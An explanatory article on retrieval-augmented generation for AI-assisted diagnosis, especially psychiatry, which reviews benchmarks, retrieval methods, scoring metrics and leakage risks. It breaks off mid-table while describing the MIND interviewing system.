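# Retrieval-augmented generation for clinical diagnosis: when retrieving disease knowledge helps, and when the benefit depends on the data

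## How a language model interviews a patient, looks things up and diagnoses

Diagnosis means identifying the disease that explains a patient's symptoms, history and test results. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of what it reads. Given a description of a patient, it can attempt a diagnosis by naming a disease, usually with reasons. In some systems, the model also interviews the patient. It asks questions, reads the replies, decides when it has enough information and then gives a diagnosis.

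In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a separate program searches an outside collection of text (the knowledge store), selects the passages that best match the case, and adds them to the model's input next to the conversation. The model itself does not change. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 251 medical studies of the technique and attributes its appeal to three limits of language models. Their training stops at some date while medicine keeps changing, they sometimes produce statements with no factual basis, and they have no access to a hospital's own guidelines and patient records. Psychiatry and neurology together account for 24 of the studies, half as many as internal medicine.

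### From the first complaint to the diagnosis

Suppose a 34-year-old woman writes to a clinic's chat system that she has felt low for two months and can hardly get out of bed. Her symptoms fit a depressive episode, but they also fit an underactive thyroid or bipolar disorder, in which depressed periods alternate with periods of abnormally elevated mood. The model writes a question, she answers, and the model rereads the whole conversation, including her answer, before writing the next question. Many systems also keep a differential diagnosis, a working list of the diseases that are still possible. Eventually the model stops writing questions and gives one disease as its diagnosis.

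Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned this loop into a test with explicit rules. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each one down to an opening of two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antimicrobial treatment has not helped. The model may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it can commit only once. Each test adds to the total cost, so ordering every test counts against the model. In their own system, the model commits once its certainty reaches a threshold.

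Other systems divide the interview into phases that follow a set order. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, has five: intake, history taking, validation of the provisional diagnosis, delivery of the assessment and wrap-up (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). During history taking, it chooses questions based on its current hypotheses and the information still missing, rather than following a fixed script. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct any mistakes.

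A psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on what the patient reports and how the patient behaves, so the interview provides most of the evidence. If the interviewer leaves out a question, the missing information is hard to recover later.

### Where a lookup can enter

Most medical RAG systems search by meaning. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "I can hardly get out of bed" and "marked loss of energy" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close together. The system computes embeddings for the whole knowledge store in advance, then embeds the query and returns the k entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's, called the top-k. Of the 224 studies that reported a search method in the review by Yang and colleagues, 189 used embeddings alone, 11 matched words and 24 combined the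 two.

The model can use search results to choose its next question. For the woman above, a search might return entries on depressive episodes, bipolar disorder and thyroid disease. The bipolar entry mentions periods of elevated mood with little need for sleep, so the model asks whether she has ever had a week like that. *LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese psychiatric benchmark, tests this use of retrieval by giving the doctor model guidelines for the three most likely diagnoses while it plans what to ask.

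Retrieval can also supply the list of candidate diseases. In *MRD-RAG* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), whose method the benchmark borrows, the model first judges whether the patient's latest message makes a new search worthwhile. If it does, the model searches using everything the patient has said so far. The query excludes the doctor model's own remarks because its early guesses are often wrong and would bring up unrelated diseases. The search returns candidate diseases, the model compares them with one another and with what the patient has said, and a further step writes either a question or a diagnosis. Because a single search shapes both the candidate list and the questioning, we can't tell from a change in the final score alone which of the two was responsible.

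The lookup can also wait until the final decision. *ICA-RAG* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a summary of the medical record and documents on several suspected diseases. The prompt also includes a warning that the documents may contain errors and an instruction to "avoid blindly following them". Retrieval at this stage can change how the model weighs the evidence, but it cannot supply the patient's answer to a question that the interview left out.

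### What the search brings back

Systems usually retrieve general disease knowledge, such as diagnostic criteria, guidelines, textbook chapters and research papers. Yang and colleagues count 90 studies that drew on scientific literature, 68 on clinical guidelines and 31 on textbooks. Much of this material is public, and a large model's training data probably included a good part of it, or close paraphrases.

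Records of other patients are a different kind of evidence. Each record shows how a disease presented in one person, in that person's words or a clinician's, and which diagnosis the clinician settled on. Records from the same hospital also reflect local habits of diagnosis, which may differ from the textbook. The danger is leakage, meaning that information about the test answers reaches the system. If some test patients are also in the stored records, the search may simply return their diagnoses.

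A model can also look up the patient's own chart. A five-year-old note of a hospital admission for mania would nearly settle the woman's case, and a model could not learn about that admission from medical training. Yang and colleagues found 34 studies that used electronic health records, a category that includes both a patient's own chart and other people's. When reading the patient's chart helps, it does so by adding information about the patient, so the improvement is little evidence of whether reading the criteria for bipolar disorder helps.

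### Two ways to test, and four kinds of patient

In a static evaluation, the model receives a finished transcript or record and names a diagnosis. In a dynamic evaluation, it interviews the patient first, so the score reflects both its questioning and its reasoning. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a static evaluation published in *Science* in spring 2026. Researchers gave an OpenAI model the medical profiles and histories of emergency patients, and it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

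Nori and colleagues argue that static tests risk overstating competence. In these tests, someone has already selected the important facts and put them in one place, which hides faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. Static tests can also understate the benefit of retrieval. If a lookup mainly helps the model ask a better question, a static test can't measure that benefit, because the questions are already fixed.

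A test can use an entirely artificial patient with a synthetic record, meaning one written by a program or language model. Xu and colleagues generated 16,000 such records, sampling so that diagnoses, sex and, more loosely, ages follow the pattern of real outpatients in Shanghai. For a dynamic test, another language model plays the patient and answers from the record. Artificial patients are inexpensive to create and raise few privacy problems, but their records can contain only what the generator put in.

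A language model also plays the real-record patient, but the profile comes from a real person's record. The doctor model may ask questions that the record does not answer. Nori and colleagues first had their simulator reply that the information was not available, but found that this revealed which lines of inquiry the original clinicians had not followed. They switched to invented findings consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the simulator's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none leaked the diagnosis. The review is reassuring about leakage, but a "real" case still becomes partly synthetic as soon as the doctor model asks about something the record does not cover.

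Real transcripts record what a patient and doctor said, including vague answers and digressions. Xu and colleagues have 1,709 cases with verified transcripts from the Shanghai Mental Health Center. Transcripts work well for static testing, but they don't let a model ask the patient new questions.

Brodeur and colleagues had 100 adults chat with AMIE before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic, and checked their charts eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three entries did in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which lists came from AMIE and which from the clinic's practitioners found no significant difference in quality. The study excluded mental-health complaints, so it offers no direct evidence about psychiatric interviews.

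Some benchmarks combine patient cases from different sources. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes a test set of 2,257 cases, of which 750 come from a database of emergency and critical-care records and the rest from published case reports, outpatient records and synthetic cases. An average score over such a set can hide the fact that a method works on one kind of patient and fails on another.

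### How to score the answers

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, six have a depressive episode, three have an anxiety disorder and one has bipolar disorder. For each patient, the model picks three diseases from a longer list and ranks them. Its first choice is right for seven patients, so its top-1 accuracy is 70%. The right disease is ranked second or third for two more, so its top-3 accuracy is 90%.

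Plain accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It equals top-1 accuracy when every patient has one disease and the model gives one answer. When a patient may have several disorders at once, plain accuracy can fall well below top-1 accuracy, because strict scoring counts an answer as correct only if it names the complete set. Xu and colleagues report the two measures separately for their hardest task, which covers twelve diagnostic categories.

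Macro-F1 gives every disease equal weight, however few patients have it. For each disease the scorer counts the patients the model identified correctly (TP), the patients with the disease whom it missed (FN) and the patients to whom it wrongly gave that diagnosis (FP), and computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these values. Suppose the model in the example labels one depressed patient anxious, one anxious patient depressed, and the bipolar patient depressed.

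| Disease | Patients | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive episode | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Anxiety disorder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Macro-F1 is 0.48, far below the 70% accuracy, because the model never recognised bipolar disorder. If it had diagnosed that one patient correctly, accuracy would have risen to 80% and macro-F1 to 0.83. Macro-F1 helps show when a model neglects rare diseases, but in a small test one or two patients can change it substantially.

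### What is left for retrieval to add

Strong models already do well in simulation. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that interviews, orders tests and diagnoses, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 journal cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, but in a hospital, specialists or teams would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The journal cases were also published between 2017 and 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

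In the version that Nori and colleagues described in 2025, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps the ranked list of candidate diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the output. None is assigned to search a knowledge store. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement in the *Science* study came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added to it.

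This makes the value of retrieval somewhat puzzling. The physicians who could look things up did better by 14 percentage points, which is unsurprising, since few generalists remember the details of hundreds of rare diseases. A strong language model has more or less learned them, and very likely most published diagnostic criteria too. If retrieving those criteria still improves its diagnoses, either the text contains information the model lacked, or the model had the information but was failing to apply it.

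Some evidence suggests that models are weak at applying medical knowledge. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which models were accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the candidate diagnoses. In psychiatry, *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) reports that 18 models did well at placing patients in broad diagnostic categories but systematically failed to name the specific disorder. Gaps in knowledge could produce the same pattern, so neither result establishes that the weakness is in applying knowledge.

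The two explanations imply different patterns in the retrieval gain, which is a model's score with retrieval minus its score on the same patients without it. If models lack knowledge, the gain should be largest for small models and rare diseases, and it should shrink as models improve. If models fail to apply what they know, even a very strong model might benefit from seeing the diagnostic criteria at the right moment. But in that case, simply instructing the model to check the criteria for each candidate diagnosis before asking the next question might work nearly as well, without any search.

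## How disease descriptions and past cases are found

Retrieval can help only if the search finds relevant text, which is difficult when patients describe their symptoms in everyday words. Someone who writes "I get shaky and sweaty when I skip breakfast" may have a tumour that makes too much insulin, but the sentence shares few words with an encyclopedia entry on that tumour. How a system handles this mismatch depends on whether it searches disease descriptions, other patients' records or the patient's own chart.

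### Turning encyclopedia pages into entries

MRD-RAG, the system whose method the psychiatric benchmark borrows, searches disease descriptions that Chen and colleagues gathered from two Chinese medical encyclopedia websites. One collection covers 746 diseases of modern medicine, and the other has 130 entries from traditional Chinese medicine, which sorts patients into syndromes such as "cold phlegm obstructing the lung".

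The pages differ a lot in length and layout, and much of the text is about treatment, which doesn't help to identify a disease. So a program turns each page into a tree, with headings as branches and the text under them as leaves. It keeps the branches whose headings contain words such as "symptoms", "diagnosis" or "medical examination", along with everything below them, and drops the rest. The remaining text becomes the entry that the doctor model may later read.

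The entries use clinical language and most patients don't, so the embeddings of an entry and a patient's message may not match well even when both describe the same thing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second text for every disease, called a pseudo medical history. A language model writes it from the entry, inventing a patient who has the disease. For example, an entry on bipolar disorder might mention "distinct periods of elevated mood with decreased need for sleep", and the invented history might describe a 28-year-old who slept three hours a night for ten days last spring and felt wonderful. Such a history should be closer to what a real patient would type.

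The system uses the invented history only to find a disease, then passes that disease's encyclopedia text to the model. A made-up detail can therefore lead the search to the wrong disease, but the model isn't given that detail as evidence.

### From the patient's words to five candidates

MRD-RAG saves computation by searching only when a new message adds useful information. A reply like "yes, that's right" probably wouldn't. When it does search, it joins the patient's messages into one text and embeds that text with the same general-purpose model it used for the store.

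It then compares the query with every disease by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a query q and a disease d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

Here q · d means multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the products. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the query were (3, 4), which has length 5. A disease at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A disease at (6, 8) would score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, because it points the same way as the query and length doesn't affect the score. A disease at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. MRD-RAG ranks the diseases by this score and returns the top five.

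One of the published dialogues shows how the list of candidate diseases changes as the patient says more. A simulated 45-year-old man reports palpitations, hunger, sweating and trembling limbs. The candidates include insulinoma (an insulin-producing tumour) and a form of diabetes. The doctor model asks about blood tests, and he answers that his fasting sugar is low and his insulin is high. The system then searches again using both messages. The new list still includes insulinoma, but it also includes "functional β-cell tumor of the pancreas", which is essentially another name for the same tumour, so one disease takes up two of the five places.

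A second dialogue shows a weakness of searching by similarity. A man with a cough says that he has had no fever, nasal congestion or sore throat. The next search still returns "wind-cold invading the exterior", a syndrome whose entry lists fever and nasal congestion. Cosine similarity roughly measures whether two texts are about the same things, so a sentence denying a fever can still match an entry that lists one. The system rules out this syndrome only later, when the language model compares the candidates with what the man has said.

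### Measuring whether the search found the disease

Researchers can score the search separately from the diagnosis. Hits@k is the share of searches in which the patient's true disease is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, also takes account of how high the disease came. Each search scores 1 divided by the rank of the true disease, and MRR is the average over all N searches:

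MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N).

Take four hypothetical patients.

| True disease | Rank in the search results | Reciprocal rank | In top 1? | In top 3? | In top 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive episode | 1 | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bipolar disorder | 3 | 0.33 | no | yes | yes |
| Underactive thyroid | 4 | 0.25 | no | no | yes |
| Panic disorder | 20 | 0.05 | no | no | no |

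Hits@1 is 25%, Hits@3 is 50% and Hits@5 is 75%. MRR is (1 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.41. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving the thyroid patient's disease from fourth place to first would add 0.19, while moving the panic patient's from 20th to fifth would add only 0.04. The second change matters more for a system that reads five candidates and compares them, because it puts the correct disease among those five. Hits@k, with k set to the number of candidates the system reads, is therefore more informative than MRR.

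Chen and colleagues tested both ways of representing a disease, using only the patient's first message as the query. On their largest test set, which has 609 invented patients, searching the encyclopedia text gave a Hits@10 of 31% and an MRR of 0.17. Searching the pseudo medical histories instead raised these to 69% and 0.44. The histories also improved the search on two of the other three test sets, but made it slightly worse on the third, which has 100 public cases of traditional Chinese medicine.

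The result for the 609 patients probably overstates how well the method works. Language models wrote both the patients and the pseudo histories from the same collected disease pages, so the two are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles a real person's complaint. But the test is also hard in one respect. The simulated patient was told not to reveal too much in one message, so early searches have less information than later ones.

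A search also can't find a disease that isn't in the store. One of the public test sets has 74 cases, each with a different disease, and only 66 of those diseases are in the store. Even a perfect search could score no more than 89% on it.

### Why five candidates did better than one or nine

To choose k, Chen and colleagues drew 200 cases at random from their four test sets and ran MRD-RAG with k set to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the accuracy of each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Scores were by far the lowest with one candidate, peaked at five and then fell.

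The search results for the 609 invented patients help explain this. The search ranks the right disease first for 32% of patients, so with k = 1 the model usually reads a detailed description of a disease the patient doesn't have. The model has no other description to compare it with, and the description is bound to fit fairly well because the search picked it for that reason. A model reading only the entry on depression may well ask about depression and then diagnose it.

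Each added candidate makes the list more likely to include the right disease, but by less each time. The second and third candidates are right for another 16% of patients, or about 8% each, and the fourth to tenth add about 20%, or 3% each. Nearly all the lower-ranked candidates are therefore wrong diseases with similar symptoms. With nine candidates, at least eight are normally wrong, and the model has to read them all and work out how each differs from the others. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop beyond five candidates to these irrelevant diseases.

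I would not expect five to be the best number everywhere.

With only 200 cases, it is hard to tell with much confidence which of two neighbouring values of k is better, and the best value should depend on the store and the search. The system would need fewer candidates if the search ranked the right disease first more often, and more if the store held several entries for one disease, as with the insulin-producing tumour.

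### Searching the records of past patients

A store of past patients, by contrast, can hold hundreds of records with the same diagnosis. The five closest records may all come from patients with depression, which leaves the model with one candidate disease and no cases of other diseases for comparison.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *MedRAG* by combining similar records with a graph of the features that separate similar diseases. They built one version for chronic pain, using records of 551 patients with 33 diagnoses from Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, and another for DDXPlus, a large public collection of synthetic patients.

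From top to bottom, the graph's four levels are broad categories of disease, subcategories, individual diseases, and the features of each disease, such as where it hurts or which movements are difficult. Diseases that present similarly are grouped together, even if their causes differ. Some features come from the hospital's records, which a program splits into separate findings. A language model supplies the others when asked what distinguishes each disease from the diseases near it in the graph.

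For a new patient, the system splits the description into separate features and uses embeddings to match each one to the most similar features from the records, ignoring matches below a set similarity. Each matched feature counts as one vote for the nearest subcategory in the graph, and the system selects the subcategory with the most votes. It then gives the model the diseases in that subcategory, their distinguishing features, and the most similar patient records.

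For example, sciatica and narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back cause similar pain, but sitting usually aggravates sciatica and relieves the pain caused by narrowing. Even if similar records don't mention sitting, the graph supplies this difference to the model.

The graph also suggests what to ask next. Zhao and colleagues give each feature f a discriminability score,

σ(f) = (n − 1) / deg(f),

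where n is the number of features and deg(f) is the number of links that f has in the graph. In a graph with 101 features, "pain in the lower back" might link to 20 diseases and score 5, while "pain gets worse when walking" might link to two and score 50. The system asks about high-scoring features first. This is a crude rule. A detail that one doctor happened to note for one patient would also have very few links, and asking about it would nearly always get the answer "no".

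A language model generated the distinguishing features, and adding the graph raised accuracy on specific diagnoses for all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested on the pain patients. This fits the view that retrieval helps models use knowledge they already have but don't apply unprompted, rather than supplying missing knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because the model that generated the features may have had knowledge that some of the tested models lacked.

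### Criteria and cases side by side

In *MoodAngels*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides whether a patient has a mood disorder, such as depression or bipolar disorder. It reads the patient's medical record, if there is one, and the answers to 16 questions selected from 13 psychiatric rating scales and tests, but doesn't interview anyone.

The system has one store of diagnostic criteria and another of 2,243 past cases from a hospital. The criteria come from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and GPT-4o rewrote them as short separate statements. For each new patient, an embedding search returns the five closest criteria and, where the design allows it, the five closest cases.

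Rewriting diagnostic criteria for search can change their meaning. According to DSM-5, clinicians may mistake attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for bipolar disorder, because both can involve rapid speech, racing thoughts and little need for sleep. Its advice is to check whether the symptoms form a distinct episode. In the rewritten store, one statement assigns these symptoms to ADHD in children and adolescents, and another assigns them to bipolar disorder in adults. The rewriting removed the advice about episodes and separated the disorders by age instead. Xiao and colleagues had the store checked by hand, but this pair is among their published examples.

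The diagnosing agent has three versions, built to show how much past cases matter. The first gets no cases, the second gets the retrieved cases unchanged, and the third gets a written comparison between those cases and the patient. In the full system, all three give an opinion, and if they disagree, two more agents argue for and against a mood disorder before a judge. The table gives accuracy on 561 real patients.

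| Use of past cases | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Cases shown as they are | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Cases compared with the patient | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| All three, with debate | 92.5% | 92.3% |

Xiao and colleagues interpret the rise in accuracy from 92.0% to 92.3% as confirming the clinical value of past cases. The rise amounts to about two patients, and adding past cases lowered accuracy by more than that with DeepSeek-V3. On these figures, past cases made no clear difference to average accuracy.

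Even the agent without cases did far better than plain GPT-4o, which scored 79.7%, but the agent also received its information in a different form. Its accuracy fell by 6.8 points when Xiao and colleagues gave it total scores from all 13 scales instead of the 16 selected questions. Much of the improvement over plain GPT-4o therefore seems to come from choosing the right questions, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the search for criteria contributed.

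### What cases contain that criteria do not

Past cases could still be useful for particular patients. Diagnostic criteria list the symptoms a disorder requires, but not how often the disorder occurs at a given clinic. If four of the five most similar past patients had depression and one had bipolar disorder, that gives a rough estimate of the odds for someone with these symptoms at that clinic. This works only if the stored cases are representative of the clinic's patients. For their DDXPlus test, Zhao and colleagues stored 240 records for each of 49 diagnoses, so rare diseases appear as often as common ones.

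Records also show how local clinicians name things. In the Singapore data, several doctors wrote the diagnoses without a shared standard, and some recorded a type of pain instead of a disease. A model with only textbook knowledge could reach a sensible diagnosis but word it in a way that nobody at the hospital would. In the same study, giving the model randomly chosen records worked better than giving it none. This may be partly because even a random record, which contains almost no information about the patient being diagnosed, shows how doctors at the hospital write diagnoses.

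Some patients don't fit the usual description. Xiao and colleagues mention severe depression in which the patient shows no obvious low mood, only a "hopeless calmness" along with thoughts of suicide. A narrative record can convey details like this that a list of symptoms may leave out. In another of their cases, a patient reported low mood and suicidal thoughts, and the record also noted delusions and talking to oneself. The five closest DSM-5 criteria covered mood, personality and neurocognitive disorders, but not schizophrenia, which was the actual diagnosis. The full system diagnosed it correctly after retrieving past cases and holding a debate, but we can't tell from this one case which step led to the correct diagnosis.

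### How similar patients can mislead

A past record includes its diagnosis, which the model can simply copy. For typical patients, this often gives the right answer. Copying is most likely to fail for someone like the woman with two months of low mood, if she turns out to have bipolar disorder. While she is depressed, her closest matches will mostly be people with ordinary depression, so copying their diagnosis would miss the bipolar disorder. Xiao and colleagues withheld past cases from one of their agents to limit this kind of interference.

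Labels can also leak through the form of a record. In the MoodAngels data, people without a mental disorder, who make up 315 of the 561 test patients, have questionnaire results but no medical record. Xiao and colleagues did not tell the agents about this pattern, but an agent given retrieved cases could learn it, because every past case with an empty record is labelled as healthy.

Near-duplicates can cause leakage even when no record is in both the store and the test set. A patient who visited twice may have one visit in each, and the search will very likely find the stored one. This raises the score without making the system better at diagnosing new patients. Synthetic collections may have a milder version of this problem, since the same generator produces both the stored and the test patients and may create similar cases in each.

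Bias is harder to detect. For example, if a hospital's clinicians rarely ask depressed patients about past periods of elevated mood, they may record depression in many people who have bipolar disorder. The system would then retrieve these misdiagnosed cases as precedents. If the test patients come from the same hospital, their reference diagnoses contain the same mistakes, and retrieval would improve the model's score by making it agree with the hospital's diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

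### Searching the patient's own chart

Searching the patient's own chart avoids the problem of misleading neighbours, but a long chart is hard to search. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task, with 1,268 artificial patients and 5,602 visits built from medical licensing exam questions. Ten physicians tried to tell five of these charts from five real ones converted to the same format. They were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

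In the diagnosis task, the model must reconstruct the list of a patient's main diagnoses across all visits. The score is an F1 that gives more weight to more severe diagnoses. For example, one patient has a burst appendix with septic shock (weight 2), a crisis of very high blood sugar eight months later (weight 2) and respiratory failure eight months after that (weight 3).

Park and colleagues ran three models on the same 100 patients under three conditions. In the single-turn condition, the model received the relevant parts of the chart and answered immediately. In the second, it received the same material but worked as an agent, with 13 tools for searching the chart and up to 40 actions. In the third, it worked as an agent but received only a patient identifier and had to find the evidence itself.

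| Severity-weighted F1 on diagnosis | Chart given, single turn | Chart given, agent | Agent finds its own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 |

Agents that found their own evidence scored 0.14 to 0.34 higher than the single-turn models. For GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large, working as an agent slightly lowered scores on its own, and the whole improvement came from letting the model choose its own evidence. Llama 4 Scout gained both from working as an agent and from choosing its evidence.

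Surprisingly, Llama 4 Scout was the weakest of the three models in a single turn but the best as an agent. The way the charts are built may explain this. From the second visit on, each note's medical history opens with a list of the patient's active problems, including the correct diagnoses from all earlier visits. The doctor's assessment and plan were hidden from the agents, but this list remained. An agent that opened the latest note could have read off most of the answers, which takes good searching but little medical reasoning.

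The advantage did not carry over to the benchmark's other tasks: summarising a chart, ranking the passages relevant to a diagnosis, and working out what question a vague imaging order was meant to answer. Given the same chart, agents scored lower than single-turn models in all nine combinations of model and task. Letting agents find their own evidence changed the score by no more than 0.03 in five of the nine. Agents also took in more text in sessions that ended without a usable answer than in successful ones (145,000 tokens, or word fragments, against 60,000), so some may have retrieved more than they could handle.

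Park and colleagues tested only one agent design, and their charts do not simulate the missing notes, contradictions and documentation errors found in real charts. If a clinician wrongly recorded depression five years ago and later notes repeated it, an agent that searches the chart well would find the wrong diagnosis several times.

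## How retrieved criteria change the questions and the diagnosis

A good search gives the model a description of each likely disease, but the model still has to find out how much of each description fits the patient. For example, the entry on depression may rule out anyone who has had a manic episode, but this helps only if the model asks about mania. Recent tests suggest that models lose much of their accuracy at this stage, so retrieved criteria could help considerably.

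### What a model loses by having to ask

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same exam and journal cases in two versions. In the static version, the model read a structured record with up to 24 fields. In the dynamic version, it started from a brief note and could spend up to 20 turns questioning a simulated patient, who answered from the same record. Every model was less accurate in the dynamic version, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model in the dynamic version, fell from 72% to 42%.

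A language model acting as judge rated about 90% or more of the models' questions relevant, yet the models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the facts in the record. Coverage alone doesn't explain which models did well. Kimi-K2.5 did well after uncovering just 14% of the facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 uncovered 30% and diagnosed only 25% of patients correctly. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the model asks the one or two questions that separate the likely diseases. Longer interviews didn't make up for missing those questions, and accuracy mostly levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

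Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases. They reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12 turns. The residents reliably asked targeted questions, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat, whereas the models fell back on general screening questions.

Mohamed and colleagues also classified 943 wrong consultations by three of the models. In 30% of them, the model never asked a question the reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or suggested more tests instead of naming a disease, even after collecting enough evidence. Retrieved criteria directly address the unasked questions. They might also reduce the hedging, if the model can use them to check that the patient already meets the requirements for a diagnosis.

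Models also answer too early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 1,035 multiple-choice cases, one piece per turn, without the models having to ask for information. When the models saw the diagnostic question at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information, they still gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. With this setup, GPT-5-mini's first answers on the largest set of cases were right 76.5% of the time. When the question came only after the last piece of evidence, it scored 95.0%, almost the same as when it read the whole case at once.

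GPT-5-mini was more likely to answer hastily when it saw striking evidence early. When Fang and colleagues placed the laboratory results in the second turn, the model answered immediately in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when the results came in the middle and 8% when they came last. A retrieved disease description that closely matches the patient's first complaint could plausibly also prompt a hasty answer, while a list of unchecked criteria might give the model a reason to ask another question.

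In psychiatry, newer models do fairly well but still misdiagnose some patients. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. Each patient reveals a hidden symptom or other fact only when asked about it. Five models interviewed these patients using only their own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, naming the right disorder for 76% or 77% of patients, depending on which model played the patient.

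Shin and colleagues also measured how much of the required evidence for its own diagnosis each model had collected by the end. The averages ranged from 58% to 73%, so even the most thorough model left about a quarter of the requirements unchecked. Retrieved criteria would list these items. But the patients and the scoring both come from a graph based on DSM-5, so following the manual closely may help more in this test than it would with real patients.

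### The analyzer and the doctor

MRD-RAG uses its five retrieved disease descriptions in two steps, both performed by the same language model. In the analyzer step, the model reads the descriptions and the conversation, then writes notes on what the diseases have in common, how they differ, how well each fits the patient and what to ask next. In the doctor step, it reads the conversation and the notes, then writes a question or a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues separated the steps because a model may struggle to process several long descriptions while also writing a reply. The disadvantage is that the doctor step can't use details from the descriptions that the analyzer leaves out of its notes.

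In the dialogue with the man who had insulinoma, the question about blood tests came from the analyzer's notes. A blood-sugar result separates insulinoma, which lowers blood sugar, from the form of diabetes on the list, which raises it. But a model without retrieval would probably have asked the same question, because the man began by saying he had symptoms of low blood sugar. After his answer, the doctor step suggested insulinoma and recommended measuring his blood sugar and insulin, although he had just reported both.

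The three-round limit in these tests also makes the questions less selective. The doctor step's first reply to this man asked about tests, sex, age, other symptoms, diet, exercise and medication all at once. Chen and colleagues did not test the system without the analyzer, so we can't tell how much the written comparison helps beyond giving the model the descriptions.

### One criterion, one question

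A single retrieved line could matter in the case of the woman with two months of low mood. Suppose her first few answers show that she sleeps badly, has little energy and no longer enjoys anything. The model's next question might be about her appetite, and if she answers that she is eating less, its output might be a diagnosis of a depressive episode.

Now suppose the search has returned the criteria for major depression, which rule out the diagnosis for anyone who has ever had a manic episode or a milder, hypomanic one. Nothing the patient has said shows whether she has had either, so the model asks if she has ever gone several days on very little sleep and still felt full of energy. She says that for about a week last autumn she slept four hours a night, took on two extra projects and talked so fast that her friends remarked on it. The model asks how much trouble this caused and whether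 she was taking any drugs at the time, then diagnoses bipolar disorder.

A hypothetical example shows why the question about sleep and energy is more useful than the one about appetite. Suppose that of 100 patients with her symptoms, 85 have depression and 15 have bipolar disorder.

| Question | "Yes" among 85 with depression | "Yes" among 15 with bipolar disorder | Chance of bipolar disorder after "yes" | After "no" |
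|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you eating less? | 51 | 9 | 9/60 = 15% | 6/40 = 15% |
| Little sleep but full of energy? | 4 | 12 | 12/16 = 75% | 3/84 = 4% |

Loss of appetite is equally common in both groups, so either answer leaves the chance of bipolar disorder at 15%. Asking about it still helps to establish that she is depressed.

### A running record of what is missing

In *MIND*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an interviewing system around such unanswered checks. On every turn, it converts the conversation into a "typed state", a record with five labelled fields. The right-hand column comes from their published example of a student who has been tired and sleeping badly for three months.

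| Field | Contents | Near the start of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Observed evidence | What the patient has reported | Tiredness, poor sleep, trouble keeping up with school |
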